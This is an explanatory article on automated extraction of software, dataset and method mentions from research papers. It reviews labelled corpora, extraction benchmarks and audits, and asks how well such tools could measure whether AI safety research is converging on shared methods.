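# Automated extraction of software, dataset and method mentions from research papers, and its use for measuring shared methods in AI safety

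## What is extracted from papers, and why citations are not enough

Automated mention extraction is a branch of text mining that lists the software, datasets and methods named in research papers. These lists can help software authors get credit for tools that other scientists rely on. Funders can use them to see which tools a science depends on, and anyone repeating an experiment can use them to find out what it ran on. Researchers can also use the lists to track whether a field's papers share more tools over time. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is a young field whose papers range from mathematical argument to experiments on the insides of language models. The lists might help show whether its researchers are settling on common tools.

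An invented sentence from an AI safety paper gives the basic vocabulary:

> Using TransformerLens, we apply activation patching to the model's answers on TruthfulQA.

TransformerLens is a software library for inspecting the inner workings of language models. Activation patching is a technique of copying some of a model's internal values from one run into another to see how the output changes. TruthfulQA is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, many of which invite a popular but false answer.

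Each of the three names in the sentence is a *mention*, a stretch of text that refers to a piece of software, a dataset, a model or a method. The *entity* is the thing it refers to. Another paper may write "Transformer Lens" or "the TransformerLens package", and one paper may name the library forty times, but all of these are mentions of a single entity. The *type* is the kind of thing the entity is, here Software, Method and Dataset. *Use* means that the authors ran the software, trained or tested on the dataset, or applied the method. The invented authors used all three. A sentence such as "Activation patching can mislead when a model has backup mechanisms" mentions the same method but does not report using it, and a count that ignores the difference will include papers that only criticize a method among those that use it.

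### Why reference lists fall short

Citation databases already record which papers cite which. Counting citations would be enough to measure how widely TruthfulQA is used if everyone who used it cited the paper that introduced it, and nobody else did.

The best-known evidence that citations are not enough comes from biology. In *Software in the scientific literature*, Howison and Bullard (2016) examined 90 randomly chosen biology articles by hand, 30 from each of three bands of journal impact. They searched captions, reference lists and supplements as well as the main text. They found 286 mentions of software, in 59 of the articles (65%). Only 37% of the mentions cited a publication. Another 31% gave just a name, and 19% gave the maker and its city in brackets, as papers do for laboratory instruments. Howison and Bullard classed 43% of all mentions as informal, a group that includes bare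 names, web addresses, references to only a project's name or website, and a few mentions of unnamed software. Of all mentions, 56% had no entry in the reference list.

The results for versions were worse. The 59 articles contained 182 pairings of an article with a piece of software. The article gave a version in 28% of these pairings, and Howison and Bullard could still find that version in 5% (ten pairings). This matters for comparing results because two papers that name the same package may be based on quite different code.

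Later studies show little sign of improvement. *Understanding progress in software citation* (2022) repeats the exercise on 210 mentions from coronavirus research published since 2016, and 82% of them had no bibliographic reference. The comparable figure for biology is 56%, but the samples differ in field and selection method, so this is weak evidence of a decline in citation. *Don't mention it* (Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2024) samples fewer than 70 mentions from recent papers in each of two large datasets of extracted mentions. About 30% of the mentions in each sample cited a publication, compared with 37% in Howison and Bullard's study.

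Even a formal citation can miss the software, because it usually points to an article about it. In *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, Mockus (2026) reviews the case of lme4, a statistics package whose users cite it through more than ten different objects in over a hundred inconsistent forms. Counting citations to any one object catches about half the total. He also reports that Semantic Scholar, a large citation database, drops 22.9% of references made directly to software. In *Software citation principles*, Smith, Katz and Niemeyer (2016) asked authors to cite software on the same basis as papers, partly because omissions leave gaps in the record of a field's progress. Of the 210 coronavirus-era mentions, three had a reference-list entry for the software itself, and none of those entries included a persistent identifier.

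Biology's percentages should not be applied unadjusted to AI safety. Machine learning benchmarks usually come with a paper, which makes them easier to cite than a laboratory's image-analysis program. But counting those citations can overstate how often a benchmark is used, because researchers also cite its paper for its argument or to criticize the benchmark, and the reference list looks the same in every case.

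### From PDF to count

Reading the text of papers recovers much of what reference lists leave out, but Howison and Bullard's sample of 90 articles is far too small to show which software a field shares. The most popular software in the sample appeared in only four articles, so they declined to rank packages. Larger studies need a series of programs to extract the mentions automatically.

| Step | What happens | Result for the invented sentence |
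|---|---|---|
| Collect | A rule, the *corpus boundary*, decides which papers belong to the field | The paper is in, or its mentions never count |
| Convert | A parser turns the PDF into text with its sections marked | The sentence, ideally in one piece |
| Find | A recogniser marks the words that name things | "TransformerLens", "activation patching", "TruthfulQA" |
| Type | It gives each mention a type | Software, Method, Dataset |
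| Disambiguate | A program groups mentions of the same entity | "TransformerLens" joins "Transformer Lens" from other papers |
| Link | It connects the entity to a record of the actual thing | A code repository; a data page; for the technique, perhaps nothing |
| Judge use | It separates use from discussion | Used, in all three cases |
| Count | It adds up papers for each entity | One more paper for each |

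Most of the drop in the number of papers can happen before any program searches them for names. *Understanding progress in software citation* started with 490,904 entries in a collection of coronavirus research, obtained 211,213 open-access full texts, and found 295,609 software mentions in 76,448 of them. A later step checked names against Wikidata, a public database, to remove false hits, including algorithms not tied to a particular program. That makes sense for a census of software, but people studying shared methods would want to keep those algorithms. Human coders also find the distinction hard to draw. When Howison and Bullard's coders disagreed, the most complex cases were about whether a sentence referred to a piece of software or to the abstract scientific model.

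Converting a PDF to text introduces many errors. A PDF stores characters and their positions on a page, often with no record of which characters make up a paragraph, a caption or a table. The usual tool for rebuilding that structure is GROBID, an open-source program that supplies the text for several of the largest open collections of papers. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta, 2026) describes how it works. GROBID breaks the file into small units of text, each with its page, position and font. One model sorts blocks of these units into zones such as header, body, footnotes, bibliography and annex. Another labels each unit in the body and annex as paragraph, section title, figure, table, equation and so on. Figures and tables then go to specialised models, and the rest becomes the running text.

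PDF parsers have particular trouble with tables. On a test set of papers from arXiv, the preprint server where much AI research appears, GROBID scored 0.43 out of 1 for locating tables. Foppiano and colleagues raised the score to 0.93 by adding a program that uses an image of the page to locate tables and figures. They did not retrain GROBID's own table model, which had been trained on just 75 tables, and the contents of cells are still extracted less reliably than their location. Other tools also struggle with tables. *A Benchmark of PDF Information Extraction Tools* (2023) compares ten, and the best of them did much worse on tables than on other parts of a paper. This is a problem for machine-learning papers because the names of benchmarks and rival methods often appear in the headings of a results table. When a parser misses a table, the table's text can end up in the neighbouring paragraph,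 where a recogniser trained on ordinary sentences has to process a string of names and decimals.

A program that reads only the body of a converted paper will skip footnotes, appendices, and data and code availability statements. GROBID's documentation lists separate labels for all three, so the text survives conversion. AI papers often put library versions, training data and secondary benchmarks in an appendix.

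Newer parsers read the page as an image and generate the text. The best one that Foppiano and colleagues tested on materials-science articles got about 6% of words wrong, compared with 12% for plain GROBID, but cost roughly fifty times as much per document. The generated text may also contain words that aren't in the paper, which is a problem when collecting names. Parsing the PDF is often unnecessary for arXiv papers, because authors usually upload the LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to make the PDF. The source explicitly labels tables and appendices.

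### Precision, recall and the unit of scoring

Researchers test an extraction program by comparing its output with a gold-standard corpus, a set of papers that trained people have labelled. For example, if people find 20 mentions of TransformerLens in a handful of papers and the program extracts 16 strings, of which 12 are right, it has missed 8 mentions and extracted 4 wrong strings.

- *Precision* is the share of extracted items that are correct: 12/16, or 75%.
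- *Recall* is the share of the items really present that the program extracted: 12/20, or 60%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 67%. It sits nearer the lower figure, so a program can't earn a good F1 by doing well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose that 16 of the 20 true mentions are in one paper and the other four are in four different papers. If the program's 12 hits are all in the first paper, it has found one of the five papers that name the library, so its recall per paper is 20%. If it finds eight mentions in the first paper and all four of the single mentions, its recall per paper is 100%. Precision, recall and F1 per mention are the same in both cases. The effect of the four wrong strings also depends on where they are. They create no false adopters if they are all in a paper that does name the library, but four if they are spread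 over four papers that don't.

Mentions in real papers are about this unevenly distributed. In the coronavirus collection, articles that mentioned any software had between 1 and 330 mentions each. About 41% of those articles had exactly one, but together they accounted for only a tenth of all mentions. A score per mention therefore mostly reflects papers that name software repeatedly, where missing one mention hardly matters, while a count of how many papers share a tool depends heavily on papers with few mentions.

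Extraction scores also depend on the unit being scored. In GROBID's *Benchmarking PubMed Central*, the program's F1 under exact matching is 83% for the separate fields of a bibliographic reference (author, date, title and so on) but 44% for whole references, where every field must be right.

Precision also depends on the test papers. Soric, Manolescu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents*, point out that earlier test sets for table extraction contained only pages with tables. This inflates precision because the program is never tested on pages where any table it reported would be a false positive. In their arXiv sample, about one page in seven had a table. Software mentions are also sparse, and a third of the articles in Howison and Bullard's sample had none.

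This helps explain why estimates of false hits differ so much. *Understanding progress in software citation* sampled one mention per article and judged 5% of them false. Druskat and colleagues checked another team's extraction from the same coronavirus collection and found that 69 of 150 sampled mentions were not software. Much of that gap probably comes from the extraction programs, since the dataset with fewer false hits had been through extra filtering. Druskat and colleagues also checked a larger biomedical dataset, sampling one mention for each distinct name, and found that 23 of 100 were not software. Under that method, a garbled string that occurs once counts as much as a package named in thousands of papers, so 23% is the rate for distinct names and may overstate the rate across all mentions.

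### The convergence question

Suppose a pipeline finds TransformerLens in 5% of one year's AI safety papers and in 25% of those published three years later, with similar rises for a few benchmarks and techniques. Would that show *methodological convergence*, a rise over time in how much a field's papers use the same tools, datasets and methods?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described immature fields as contests between schools that disagree about methods and even about which problems are worth solving. He considered a field mature once its members shared model solutions, along with the instruments and techniques that go with them. Shared instruments also make results comparable, so one group can build on another's measurements without first repeating them.

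A rise in shared names does not by itself show that researchers share methods. They may be naming a tool more often without using it more often, or the extraction may have improved. The rule for which papers count as AI safety may also have admitted many papers from one subfield that favours a particular library. Concentration indices, which measure how far use gathers on a few entities, would rise in each of these cases. Some tools are also not specific to any research area. Mockus describes PyTorch, a general library for building neural networks, as part of a largely invisible layer on which much other software depends. If more AI safety papers named it, the most likely explanation would be that more of them report experiments, and researchers could still disagree deeply about how to test a model for deception.

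## Finding software mentions

Researchers disagree about how well programs can find the names of software in papers. Mockus treats this step as solved and argues that the remaining difficulty is connecting a name to the program it refers to. *The software space of science* (2026), a study that uses extracted mentions as its data, describes reliable extraction at scale as an open challenge. The best extraction programs score about 0.9 out of 1 on labelled test sentences, but people who check the output from large collections of papers find far more errors than that score suggests. The gap comes partly from how researchers build the tests and partly from disagreement about what counts as software.

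### What counts as software

Most software mentions are names. SoFAIR, a project that builds extraction tools, also covers implicit mentions in its documentation. *Software Mention Extraction and Disambiguation* gives the example of "a script in R", where the script is unnamed. Such mentions can't be used to show that two papers share a tool, so a study of convergence can ignore them, but it needs a rule for several other borderline cases.

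Datasets of software mentions classify programming languages differently. In *A large dataset of software mentions in the biomedical literature*, Istrate, Li and colleagues (2022) told the expert curators who sorted extracted names to count languages such as Java and R as software. Schindler and Dietze (2021), in *SoMeSci*, put languages in a category called programming environments, together with the compilers and interpreters that run them. SoFAIR has separate labels for languages and environments, but its documentation gives Python as an example of both. A separate label for languages would help with AI safety papers, because Python, like PyTorch, is too general to be good evidence of shared methods.

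Web services cause similar trouble. The curators accepted SurveyMonkey, an online questionnaire tool. They rejected Facebook, calling it a "web platform", and GitHub, a code-sharing site, calling it a "database". *The role of software in science* (2022), a later paper from the SoMeSci group, counts a web service as software only if it does more than filter access to data. Its results still list GitHub among the ten most-mentioned pieces of software in decision science. Two datasets can therefore disagree about a very common name even when the programs that produced them read the text correctly.

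Algorithms are also hard to separate from packages with the same name. BLAST, for example, is both a method for comparing genetic sequences and the program that carries it out. Istrate and colleagues told their curators to choose "software" when in doubt, and in the end counted algorithms as software too. Their examples include Adam, a neural network training procedure that many libraries implement. Schindler and Dietze also found the line hard to draw, because authors tend to name a program after its algorithm, and they concluded that annotators need outside knowledge to decide. The distinction matters for AI safety because one group may do activation patching with TransformerLens and another with its own code, so they share a technique but no software.

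Both sets of rules predate ChatGPT, so a language model called through an API (an interface for sending requests to a program over the internet) is a new case. It fits both definitions fairly well because it is hosted software that does more than retrieve data. A model whose weights researchers download is a less clear case, because the weights do nothing until another program loads them. The model's role also varies. In one paper GPT-4 grades the answers, which makes it a tool, and in another it is the system being tested for deception. Anyone counting tools in AI safety papers would do better to give language models their own type than to group them with libraries.

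### The labelled corpora

The Howison Lab at the University of Texas at Austin released SoftCite, a corpus of 4,093 software mentions in 4,971 open-access articles (Howison Lab, 2021). About half the articles are from biomedicine and half from economics, and all date from 2010 or earlier. The annotators also marked the software's publisher, version and web address wherever the text gave them. According to Druskat and colleagues, the lab paid 36 student assistants over two years to annotate the articles.

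SoMeSci contains 3,756 mentions from 1,367 articles in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical papers. Schindler and Dietze's team read only 100 of those articles in full. They took the methods section from 480 others, sentences with common software names from 677, and sentences announcing new software from the remaining 110. Their labels are more detailed than SoftCite's. They record each mention's software type (application, plug-in, operating system or programming environment) and whether the paper's authors used the software, created it or only referred to it.

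To test consistency, two people labelled the same tenth of the material, excluding sentences that announced new software. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about plug-ins (F1 of 0.72) than about applications (0.94), although the material they both labelled included only 26 plug-ins.

The third corpus, SoFAIR's *Dataset*, covers more fields, with over 9,000 mentions in nearly 500 papers from 18 disciplines. Its annotators followed the SoftCite guidelines. They corrected the output of an existing extraction program instead of annotating from scratch, which saves time but makes it easier to overlook mentions the program missed. The 9,000 figure probably includes versions, creators and other details as well as software names. In SoFAIR's experiments, the most frequent label occurs only about 3,100 times across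 the training and test papers.

### How a program labels a sentence

A recogniser tags every token, which is roughly a word or punctuation mark. B marks the first token of a name, I marks any later token in that name, and O marks tokens outside names. The example below is simplified from *The role of software in science*. In it, SPSS Statistics is a statistics program and 16 is its version.

| Token | Tag from the model | Tag after repair |
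|---|---|---|
| We | O | O |
| used | O | O |
| SPSS | B-Application | B-Application |
| Statistics | I-Application | I-Application |
| 16 | I-Version | B-Version |
| . | O | O |

The program first splits the sentence into tokens. A language model then turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the words around it, so the "R" in "we analysed the data in R" gets different numbers from the "R" in an author's initials. A small extra layer converts those numbers into a score for each possible tag, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If z_t is the score for tag t, the probability of t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all tags k. The program picks the most probable tag for each token.

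The model picks each tag separately, so it can produce an invalid sequence. In the example, it has tagged "16" as the inside (I) of a version number with no beginning (B). A rule changes any such I to a B. The program then joins each B to the I tags that follow it, which gives the application "SPSS Statistics" and the version "16".

The language model learns to do this in two stages. Developers first train it to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. SciBERT, the model behind many software extractors, was trained this way on scientific papers, 82% from biomedicine and 18% from computer science. In the second stage, researchers fine-tune the model on a labelled corpus, adjusting its weights until it gives high probability to the tags that the annotators chose.

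*The role of software in science* reports an F1 of 0.88 for finding software names with a version of SciBERT fine-tuned on SoMeSci. For plug-ins, the F1 was only 0.50, and the program found and correctly labelled just 41% of them. This is a bad sign for measuring shared methods in AI safety, because the SoMeSci group's definition of a plug-in includes packages for a programming language, so TransformerLens, a Python package, would count as one. The low score overstates the problem for anyone who only needs names, since a package found but mislabelled as an application counts as an error.

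### The SOMD competitions

The Software Mention Detection task (SOMD) is a competition in which teams train programs on the same labelled sentences and submit predictions for other sentences, whose labels the organisers withhold. The 2024 edition used SoMeSci. Teams had to find each software name and give it one of 13 labels that combine the type of software with the authors' reason for mentioning it.

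*Software Mention Recognition with a Three-Stage Framework Based on BERTology Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that came third, with an F1 of 0.68. The winner scored 0.74. The third-placed system selects sentences likely to contain software, finds the names in them, and then assigns the labels. Tested alone, the name-finding stage scored about 0.85, with a recall of 0.79, so much of the loss came from assigning labels. This system, too, did badly on plug-ins, finding and correctly labelling a third of the 45 in the test set that authors had used.

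The organisers made the 2025 edition harder by also requiring teams to connect each name to its version, developer and other details (Upadhyaya, Otto and colleagues, 2025, *SOMD2025*). Each team's score was its average F1 across the two tasks. The best score was 0.89 in the first phase, where the test sentences came from SoMeSci, and 0.63 in the second, where they came from papers outside that corpus. The TU Graz team that won the second phase dropped from 0.90 to 0.68 on finding and typing names alone, then reached 0.77 with further work after the deadline.

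The team that scored 0.89 had trained partly on data from the 2024 edition, which overlapped with the test sentences. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap between phases, because the organisers' baseline system also fell from 0.89 to 0.62. The scoring is a bigger caveat because it gave every type equal weight, and the second test contained only two operating systems, so one mistake there could move the average noticeably. Even so, the drop is large, and the field didn't change, since the new papers also came from PubMed Central.

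TU Graz also tried Gemini 2, a general-purpose language model, with no labelled examples, and it scored 0.39 on names in the first phase. Today's models are much stronger, so this score is weak evidence of how well they would do. Gemini 2 also had no examples of how the annotators labelled cases like GitHub and BLAST, so some of its errors may be reasonable under a different definition.

### CZ Software Mentions and its audit

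CZ Software Mentions is one of the largest attempts to run a recogniser on real papers. Istrate and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative fine-tuned SciBERT on SoftCite and applied it to about 20.7 million papers. That total counts some papers twice, because the 3.9 million from PubMed Central overlap with the 16.8 million from publishers. The recogniser extracted 19.3 million mentions from the PubMed Central papers and 48.2 million from the publishers' papers.

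On SoftCite, the model had an F1 of 0.92, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.94. The team measured this by splitting the corpus into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. Curators then checked the 1,000 strings that the model had extracted most often from part of the PubMed Central collection, with five example sentences for each, and accepted 79.5% as software. Of the top 10,000 strings, they accepted 69.7%, rejected 21.6% and could not decide on the rest. Even experts found this hard to judge, and when four curators classified the same 100 strings as software or not, their agreement was only 0.64 on a kappa scale.

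Druskat and colleagues audited CZ Software Mentions and an earlier dataset from the same organisation, *CORD-19 Software Mentions*, which covers coronavirus research. For the coronavirus data, they drew 1,000 papers at random, sampled 100 mentions from them, and added 50 mentions they had used to test their own consistency. For CZ Software Mentions, they sampled 100 of the 6,966 names the curators had accepted and one random mention of each.

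An annotator opened each paper, searched for the extracted string and recorded whether the extraction program had captured the whole name, whether it referred to software, and how the paper cited it. For CZ Software Mentions, the annotator also checked whether the dataset's link led to the right software; the coronavirus dataset has no links. Four people labelled the same 50 mentions to measure agreement. On the set of labels that includes "not software", Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

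| Check | Coronavirus dataset | CZ Software Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Not software | 69 of 150 (46%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| Name incomplete or wrong | 19.3% | 7% |
| Linkable mentions with no link | no links in dataset | 16 of 78 (20.5%) |
| Links to several different programs | no links in dataset | 7 of 62 (11%) |
| One link, to the wrong program | no links in dataset | 36 of 55 (65%) |

The audit's abstract reverses two of these results. It says 54% of the coronavirus mentions were not software, but the results section shows that 54% were software. Mockus correctly gives the range of non-software mentions across the two datasets as 23–46%. The abstract also says 20.5% of mentions had a link, an error Mockus repeats. Of the 78 linkable mentions, 20.5% had no link and the other 62 had at least one. Only 19 of the 78, about a quarter, linked to the correct program and no other.

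The samples are small, so the true share of false hits could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 54% in the coronavirus data (150 mentions) and from about 16% to 32% in CZ Software Mentions. The 23% for CZ Software Mentions is still surprising, because the curators had already removed names they thought were not software. One likely reason is that the curators judged each name once, from a few sentences, while the auditors judged a single occurrence in a single paper. "Prism" is usually a graphing program, but in an optics paper it may be a piece of glass. The rules may also have differed. The curators accepted algorithms in general, whereas the auditors looked for signs that the paper's authors thought of the thing as software.

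### Why the test scores are so much better

An F1 of 0.92 and a false-hit rate of 23% or 46% can both be accurate, because the test and the audit used very different text.

Like the early tests of table extraction, the tests for software names contain too few passages that mention no software. SoftCite's published files leave out many sentences without software, so about 20% of the remaining sentences mention it. In SoMeSci the share is 6%, even though much of its text comes from methods sections, where software is most common. The first-phase test in SOMD 2025 had even fewer sentences without a mention, as only 18 of its 203 sentences had no labelled items.

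A program's precision depends on what share of the sentences it reads name software. Suppose a program catches 90% of the sentences that name software and wrongly marks 2% of those that don't. In a test of 1,000 sentences, 200 of which name software, it marks 180 correctly and 16 wrongly, so its precision is 92%. In 1,000 sentences from ordinary papers, perhaps only 20 name software. The program then marks 18 correctly and about 20 wrongly, so its precision falls below 50%, even though its error rates are the same.

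*Softcite Dataset Version 2* addresses this by separating paragraphs that all contain mentions from a test set of complete articles, in which mentions are as rare as they are in practice. Other published scores on SoftCite are much lower than 0.92. *The role of software in science* cites a team that reached 0.71 with a SciBERT model, and 0.74 after checking the names against Wikidata. SoFAIR's baseline scored 0.69. Different test passages probably explain much of this spread, though the programs differ too.

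Programs also do worse on papers unlike those they trained on. SoFAIR trained a model on SoftCite and its own corpus together, tested it on SoMeSci, and got an F1 of 0.64 for software names. SoFAIR also trained and tested a model on its 18-discipline corpus alone, and that model scored 0.56. Its precision was 0.80 but its recall was 0.44, so it missed more than half of the names. The variety of fields may have lowered the score, but so may the training set, which had fewer examples than the SoftCite model's.

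Rare names cause the rest of the difficulty. *The role of software in science* covers 3.2 million articles, in which about 10% of the distinct pieces of software account for 90% of the mentions, and SPSS alone accounts for over half a million. When researchers split one corpus into training and test sentences, popular names appear in both, so a program can score well largely by remembering them. This fits the results for CZ Software Mentions, whose curators accepted 79.5% of the 1,000 most frequent strings but only about 69% of the next 9,000.

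The curators and auditors looked only at what the program had extracted, so they could not measure recall, the share of software names in the 20.7 million papers that the program found. Mockus's view that detection is solved is therefore hard to accept, except perhaps for well-known software in biomedical papers.

### Using these programs on AI papers

Most of the labelled text is biomedical, and AI papers differ from it in ways that probably make extraction less accurate. Vocabulary is a lesser concern, since nearly a fifth of SciBERT's original training text was computer science, but fine-tuning also teaches a program the writing habits in the labelled corpus. Biologists often give a software maker's name and city in brackets, which is a strong clue that the preceding word is a product, but AI researchers rarely do. In the 100 articles that Schindler and Dietze's team read in full, 86%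 of the software mentions were in the methods section, while an AI paper may name its libraries in a footnote or an appendix.

The names are also harder to recognize. AI researchers depend heavily on Python packages, the type of software that the SoMeSci programs handled worst. Some packages have names that are ordinary words or technical terms. Transformers is a widely used library from the company Hugging Face, but a transformer is also the kind of neural network that most language models use, so the word appears in many AI papers that don't use the library. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models, shares its name with a common verb.

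Biomedical training data also gives a program few examples of the other things that AI researchers name. After "We use", the next word could name a library, a benchmark, a language model or a technique. A program trained only on software labels can only ignore the last three or mislabel them as software. If it mislabels them, its list of software mentioned in AI safety papers will include many benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA.

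Given the results on unfamiliar papers, an F1 between 0.6 and 0.7 seems a more realistic starting guess for these older programs on AI safety papers than 0.92. Current language models may well do better, but finding out requires testing them on AI safety papers that people have labelled in full. Schindler and Dietze estimate that labelling their 100 complete articles took 112 hours, including working out which program each name referred to, so one person could label a similar set of AI safety papers in about three weeks. Because the annotators would read every sentence, their labels could also be used to count the names a program misses.

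## Finding datasets, models and methods in machine-learning papers

AI safety groups that share no software may still use the same language models, benchmarks and techniques. To detect this overlap, a program has to find the names of datasets, models and methods in the groups' papers. Programs find datasets and models fairly well, but methods are much harder, partly because people who label papers by hand often disagree about what a method is.

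### Unnamed datasets and fuzzy methods

Authors often describe a dataset without naming it. An AI safety paper might report results on "500 harmful requests that we wrote ourselves" and later call them "our prompts". *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, a World Bank study by Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026), sorts dataset mentions into three levels: named ("Demographic and Health Survey"), descriptive ("survey of Javanese farm households") and vague ("administrative data").

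In machine-learning papers, unnamed mentions outnumber named ones. Otto, Zloch and colleagues (2023), in *GSAP-NER*, released a corpus of 100 full papers labelled by hand. The annotators marked 9,838 unnamed and 3,898 named mentions of datasets, and 8,521 unnamed and 5,012 named mentions of models. As with unnamed software, a study of convergence can ignore most unnamed mentions. The main loss is public datasets that authors used but never named.

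The same corpus shows why methods are harder to count than datasets. To measure agreement, three people labelled the same 14 papers. Otto and colleagues calculated the F1 score for each pair of annotators, treating one person's labels as the answer key, and averaged the results. Exact matching requires both annotators to mark the same words, while partial matching requires only some overlap.

| Type | Labelled mentions | Different strings | Agreement, exact | Agreement, partial |
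|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset (named) | 3,898 | 883 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Model (named) | 5,012 | 944 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| Task | 4,143 | 1,478 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Method | 12,826 | 6,547 | 47.0 | 60.7 |
| Model architecture | 2,612 | 985 | 23.7 | 34.4 |

Each distinct dataset string appears more than four times on average, compared with about twice for each method string. Many method mentions are phrases written for a single sentence, so they would be hard to match across papers even if a program found them all.

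Some of the disagreement is about where a method's name ends. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked what each claim in a paper was about. For one claim, some marked only "PBAN", the name of a neural network, while others marked "PBAN + fine-grained + bidirectional attention". In GSAP-NER, though, partial matching raises agreement on methods only from 47 to 61, so boundaries can't be the main problem, and annotators must often have disagreed about whether a phrase named a method at all.

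The definition of a method is also very broad. The *GSAP-NER Annotation Guideline 1.2*, from GESIS, the German institute that built the corpus, has annotators label "loss function", "Adam optimizer", "word embeddings" and "supervised learning" as methods. Some of these are as widespread as PyTorch, so counting them would reveal little about convergence.

### Sorting AI safety terms into types

The boundaries between types also cause trouble, as with the common AI safety term *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small neural network that researchers train to re-express a language model's internal values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Under the GESIS rules, a model is something that can be run, an architecture is a structure or conceptual type, and a method is a broader approach that may involve several steps and architectures.

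A sparse autoencoder can be labelled as a model, an architecture or a method, depending on the context. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of trained sparse autoencoders, is a model because other researchers can download and run it. In "we train a sparse autoencoder on layer 12", the phrase "a sparse autoencoder" is an unnamed model, and "sparse autoencoder" within it is also labelled as an architecture. In "we find deception features using sparse autoencoders", an annotator could reasonably choose method. The rules allow labels to change with context, but annotators agreed least on the architecture label.

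*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find out how it fails. The term names a task, a problem that researchers are trying to solve, in "a benchmark for automated red teaming", but a method in "we discovered the flaw through red teaming". Under the rules, annotators label only named tasks and skip descriptions of a process, but this doesn't separate the two uses because the name is the same in both.

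The simplest way to measure convergence is to count every paper that mentions red teaming under either label. Otherwise, if authors began to write about red teaming as a research problem rather than a method, the method count could fall while interest in it grew. Sparse autoencoders can be counted the same way, although researchers might want to count a specific release such as Gemma Scope separately, since papers that share trained weights are more closely linked than papers that share an idea.

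TransformerLens doesn't fit this scheme because GSAP-NER has no type for software. Other schemes would count it as a method. *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method type in SciERC, an older corpus, as covering techniques, models, systems, tools, components and frameworks. Someone studying AI safety papers would therefore need a separate software recogniser or a new set of labels that covers everything.

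### From abstracts to full papers

SciERC, from 2018, is still a standard test for programs that extract information from AI papers. Its six entity types are task, method, metric, material, other scientific term and generic. Datasets fall under material, along with less specific terms such as "conversational speech". Its main weakness for measuring shared methods is that it covers only abstracts, which rarely mention the software library or secondary benchmarks used.

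| Corpus | Text labelled | Entity types | Labelled mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC (2018) | 500 abstracts | 6 | about 8,100 |
| SciREX (2020) | 438 full papers | 4 | about 156,900 |
| GSAP-NER (2023) | 100 full papers | 10 | about 54,600 |
| SciER (2024) | 106 full papers | 3 | about 24,500 |
| GSAP-ERE (2025) | the GSAP-NER papers | 10 | about 62,600 |

SciREX moved to full papers and gave datasets their own type, alongside methods, tasks and metrics. Its builders, like SoFAIR's, corrected automatically generated labels instead of labelling from scratch, which let them produce so many labels.

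For *SciER*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had annotators label only specific, named datasets, methods and tasks. Annotators would label the dataset name "CoNLL03", for example, but not "a high-coverage sense-annotated corpus". Most of the papers came from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and benchmark results. Labelling only named things suits a study of convergence, but it leaves out phrases such as "our model", which often connect a dataset to the experiment that used it.

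### GSAP-ERE

*GSAP-ERE* (Otto, Gan and colleagues, 2025; appeared at AAAI 2026) revised the entity labels in the GSAP-NER papers and added relations between entities. The revised corpus has 62,619 entity mentions, 15% more than before, and 35,302 relations.

Half of the corpus's 100 papers were linked from the pages of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The other half were a random sample of machine-learning papers that mentioned both models and data. None is from after 2022, so the corpus predates most of the benchmarks and language models in today's AI safety papers.

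Five of the ten entity types cover models and what researchers do with them: named models, unnamed models, architectures, methods and tasks. Three cover data: named datasets, unnamed datasets and data sources such as Twitter, whose contents keep changing. The last two cover citation markers and web addresses.

The 18 relation types form seven groups. Two students labelled the relations in the same ten papers so the team could measure their agreement. In the table, a strict match requires the same relation, entity types and exact words, while a loose match requires the same relation and overlapping words.

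| Group | What a relation might record | Agreement (F1), strict | Agreement (F1), loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | a model has a certain architecture | 38.4 | 49.3 |
| Task binding | a dataset is a benchmark for a task | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Data provenance | a dataset comes from a certain source | 51.1 | 60.0 |
| Peer relations | the authors compare two models | 57.1 | 65.2 |
| Data usage | the authors tested a model on a dataset | 61.3 | 67.5 |
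| Referencing | a name goes with a citation | 61.6 | 73.7 |
| Data properties | a dataset has a certain size | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| All | | 53.7 | 62.8 |

The data usage group is the most relevant to shared methods, since it records which datasets the authors trained or tested on. In the invented sentence about TruthfulQA, the relation would link "the model", an unnamed mention, to the benchmark. Under SciER's rules, annotators would not label "the model", so there would be no relation to record.

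Agreement on data usage is above average but far from perfect, and agreement is lowest for the two groups that most involve methods and tasks. Four researchers later looked for patterns in the disagreements and corrected similar cases, so the final labels may be more consistent than the table suggests.

Annotators agreed more on entities after the revision. The macro-F1, which averages the scores for each entity type with equal weight, rose from 0.61 to 0.82 with exact matching and from 0.69 to 0.86 with partial matching. Some of the gain is probably real, because clearer rules and a second look remove mistakes. But this time the annotators were checking existing labels, and two people who correct a draft tend to agree more than two people who start from nothing.

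SciER suggests that this effect can be large. Its annotators checked existing entity labels for 100 papers, with a kappa of 0.94. When they labelled six newer papers from scratch, kappa fell to 0.74. Most of those six were also on unfamiliar topics, which may explain part of the drop. Still, 0.82 is probably an optimistic estimate of how well two people would agree on a fresh set of AI safety papers.

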